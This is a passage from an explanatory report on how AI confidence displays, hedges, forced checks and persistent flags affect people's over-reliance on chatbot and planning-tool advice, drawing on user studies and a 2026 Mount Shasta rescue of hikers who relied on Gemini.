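Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that the effects are weak partly because people disagree about what the number means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". This reading is dangerous in a plan because a high score would lead people to skip a check that the plan still needs. The wording "17 of the last 20 plans like this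 one worked; nobody has checked this one" expresses 85% in a way that is harder to misread.

Confidence expressed in words has a similar problem. According to Warren and colleagues, people differ widely in what they understand by "very confident", and small changes in wording matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

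Hedges also reduce trust in answers that are right. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, each question appeared with confident and doubtful wording about equally often, so the doubtful wording lowered confidence whether or not the answer was right. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers. Suppose nine plans in ten are sound, and a disclaimer on every plan makes readers reject one more plan in ten, regardless of quality. Readers then reject nine more sound plans for each additional bad one. A hedge is worth including only if it appears more often on bad plans than on good ones, which depends on how well the score behind it separates the two.

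### Marking the weak step

Readers can't tell from a single score for a whole plan which parts to check. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed ways of showing uncertainty on 192 people with university degrees but no medical jobs. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of a model that was right on four of them. One group saw no information about uncertainty, one saw a single score, and one saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score on each. The last group saw the answer with each word on a red background, which was darker for words the model had given a lower probability. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

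| | No display | Single score | Score per argument | Coloured words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

No display made people significantly more or less accurate. The coloured words raised agreement with the model by about six points both when it was right and when it was wrong, whereas a warning should lower agreement when the model is wrong. One likely reason is that a word's probability is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. A model choosing between "about" and "roughly" gives each a low probability, so either one turns red, while a wrong dose that the model always repeats has a high probability and stays white.

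People who saw scores on individual arguments checked less. They clicked on links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% for the group without a display, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues treat this as a risk, because people were relying on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. However, people with this display searched more often when the model was wrong (about 34% of cases) than when it was right (16%). They seem to have skipped mostly searches they didn't need, which is what a good uncertainty display should achieve, though it did not lead to more correct answers. The groups also saw scores produced by different methods, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the display from the quality of the scores.

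In software, highlighting the code that programmers are likely to edit seems more useful than highlighting the model's low-confidence output. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting likely edits helped programmers finish sooner. The equivalent in a project schedule would be to mark the durations that planners most often had to change in past projects.

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure reliance more finely with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If an engineer expects the copying to take 150 minutes, the tool estimates 210, and the engineer settles on 180, the weight is 30/60 = 0.5. A weight of 1 means that the engineer adopted the tool's figure. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a disclaimer and the highlighting of uncertain parts both made weights close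 to 1 less common. The paper also tested questions from a law school entrance exam and cautions that results from one task may not hold for another. A range with a stated probability, like the one for the ten-task project, would at least show the engineer which other estimates are plausible.

Another option is to show alternatives. One format that Lim and colleagues tested gave people several sampled solutions and showed how much the solutions agreed. None of the 50 participants chose it as the most helpful. That is weak evidence against alternatives in general, because the solutions were different routes to one answer. When the choice is between two databases or two bowls, readers can see from the alternatives what has to be decided, which they could not learn from a percentage.

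### Required checks and ignored warnings

A tool can also refuse to continue until someone has checked the doubtful item. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that designs that force people to think before accepting AI advice can reduce over-reliance, although people liked the most effective designs least. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research on automation in which people relied less blindly on a machine when they were accountable for the accuracy of the result. The payments in their own study also reduced blind reliance modestly.

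A tick box labelled "I have reviewed this step" is a poor check because someone can tick it without knowing anything about the step. A better check requires a fact that the reviewer can get only by looking. Before the database move, the tool could require the reviewer to read the free disk space from the new servers and enter it, then compare that figure with the size of the records. An engineer in a hurry can still invent a number, but doing so leaves a false reading on record.

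People pay less attention to checks and warnings when there are too many of them. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that all the major chatbots warn users about mistakes, yet users often accept wrong answers without question. A notice that appears under every answer doesn't help users tell which ones are wrong. In hospitals, doctors dismiss a large share of the drug-interaction alerts from their software, many of which don't matter for the patient. The 3% rejection rate for single actions in Claude Code may mean that users approve actions without checking them, or that the actions were fine. Adding a few harmless but wrong actions to the requests would show which, because users who still read the requests would reject the wrong ones.

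People ignore alerts partly for good reason. If nineteen of the last twenty were false, skipping the next one saves time and is usually safe. Tools should therefore raise fewer alerts and choose them by what is at stake. Suppose a plan has one step with 70% confidence where a mistake would cost $100, and another with 95% confidence where a mistake would cost $5,000. The expected losses are $30 and $250, so the second step deserves the reviewer's attention, but a tool that flags the lowest confidence would flag the first. If a reviewer has time for five checks, the tool should rank the steps by expected loss and flag the top five. This ranking depends on accurate confidence scores, and coding agents' scores, for example, would often put the wrong steps at the top.

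### Three hikers on Mount Shasta

On 31 August 2026, rangers and volunteers rescued three novice hikers from a canyon on Mount Shasta in California. The hikers told the sheriff's office that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for their route and packing list. According to the sheriff's statement, quoted in ABC7 Los Angeles' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed, "especially when their planned 8 hour ascent became a multi-day ordeal".

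They set out at 3 a.m. on 30 August and reached the summit at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time. On the way down in the dark, one of them fell and injured a knee, and they strayed into the canyon. Engadget's *PSA* adds that the phone they were navigating with died and the walk out took nine hours after the rangers reached them.

It is less clear how much of this was Gemini's fault. Engadget reports that the eight-hour figure came from Gemini, while the sheriff's statement blames it only for the advice on food and water. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), the lead climbing ranger, Nick Meyers, says that the information "wasn't terrible" and that the hikers also made bad decisions on the climb. None of these accounts reproduces the conversation, so we cannot tell whether Gemini expressed any doubt or what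 the hikers had told it about their experience.

The timeline shows that the plan had visibly failed long before dark. By noon the hikers had been climbing for nine hours, an hour longer than the whole ascent was supposed to take, and they were still seven hours from the top. They would not have learned this from a confidence score read at home the week before, but they might have from a line in the plan such as "if you are not at the summit by noon, turn back", because it names something they could observe and what to do about it. The database plan could have a similar line, such as "if less than half the data has copied by 1 a.m., roll back".

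### Keeping the mark when someone copies the plan

Jefferson Public Radio also mentions another visitor to the mountain, who had printed an AI-made map that Meyers called "terrible". The printout may well have left out any warnings that appeared around the map on the screen. Office documents have the same problem. Someone copies a duration from the tool into a schedule, a colleague copies the total into a report, and the director who approves the budget sees only a number.

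Most of the displays in these experiments would be lost the first time someone copied the text. A bar beside the answer, a label beneath it and a value shown when the mouse is over a word all sit outside the text, and pasting as plain text also removes background colours. A verbal hedge is copied with its sentence, but a schedule has no room for the sentence. A doubtful item stays marked only if the mark is in the same field as the value and uses words or symbols, not colour. If the field contains "210 min UNCHECKED, no data on new disks", a reader who sees it in an email, a printout or a slide can still tell what is wrong and what data would resolve it.

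In Excel, the SUM function skips cells in its range that contain text, so a duration entered as text would drop out of the total without warning and make the project look shorter. The error value #N/A is safer because it spreads to every sum that includes it. A tool could put #N/A in the duration column, with its guess in a note beside it, until someone enters a checked figure. This is a fail-safe default because the total stays missing as long as any part of it is unknown. It will irritate people, and some will type in the guess to get rid of the error, so it suits the few items that could change the decision. For the others, the tool can include its guesses in the total and write beside it "includes 3 unchecked items, 40% of the total time".

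The flag should also be harder to remove than to keep. A shared planning system could require anyone clearing a flag to enter their name and the result of the check, and could restore the flag if someone later changes the value. If another AI tool writes the summary for the director, it should receive the flags as separate data and have to list every one that affects the total, because a hedge in the middle of a paragraph is easy to leave out.

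The experiments in this section don't test whether flags survive when a plan is rewritten, because participants gave their answers in the same session in which they read the advice. In a fairly inexpensive direct test, one group would get a plan with ten items, three of them flagged and wrong, and turn it into a one-page schedule. A second group would see only the schedule, and each person would choose three items to check before approving it. If the flags survived, the second group would mostly choose the three wrong items. If the flags were lost and nothing else revealed the errors, each person would find an average of 0.9 of the three, the same as picking at random. Running the test once with the flag beside the value and once with it in the same field as the value would show how much placement matters.
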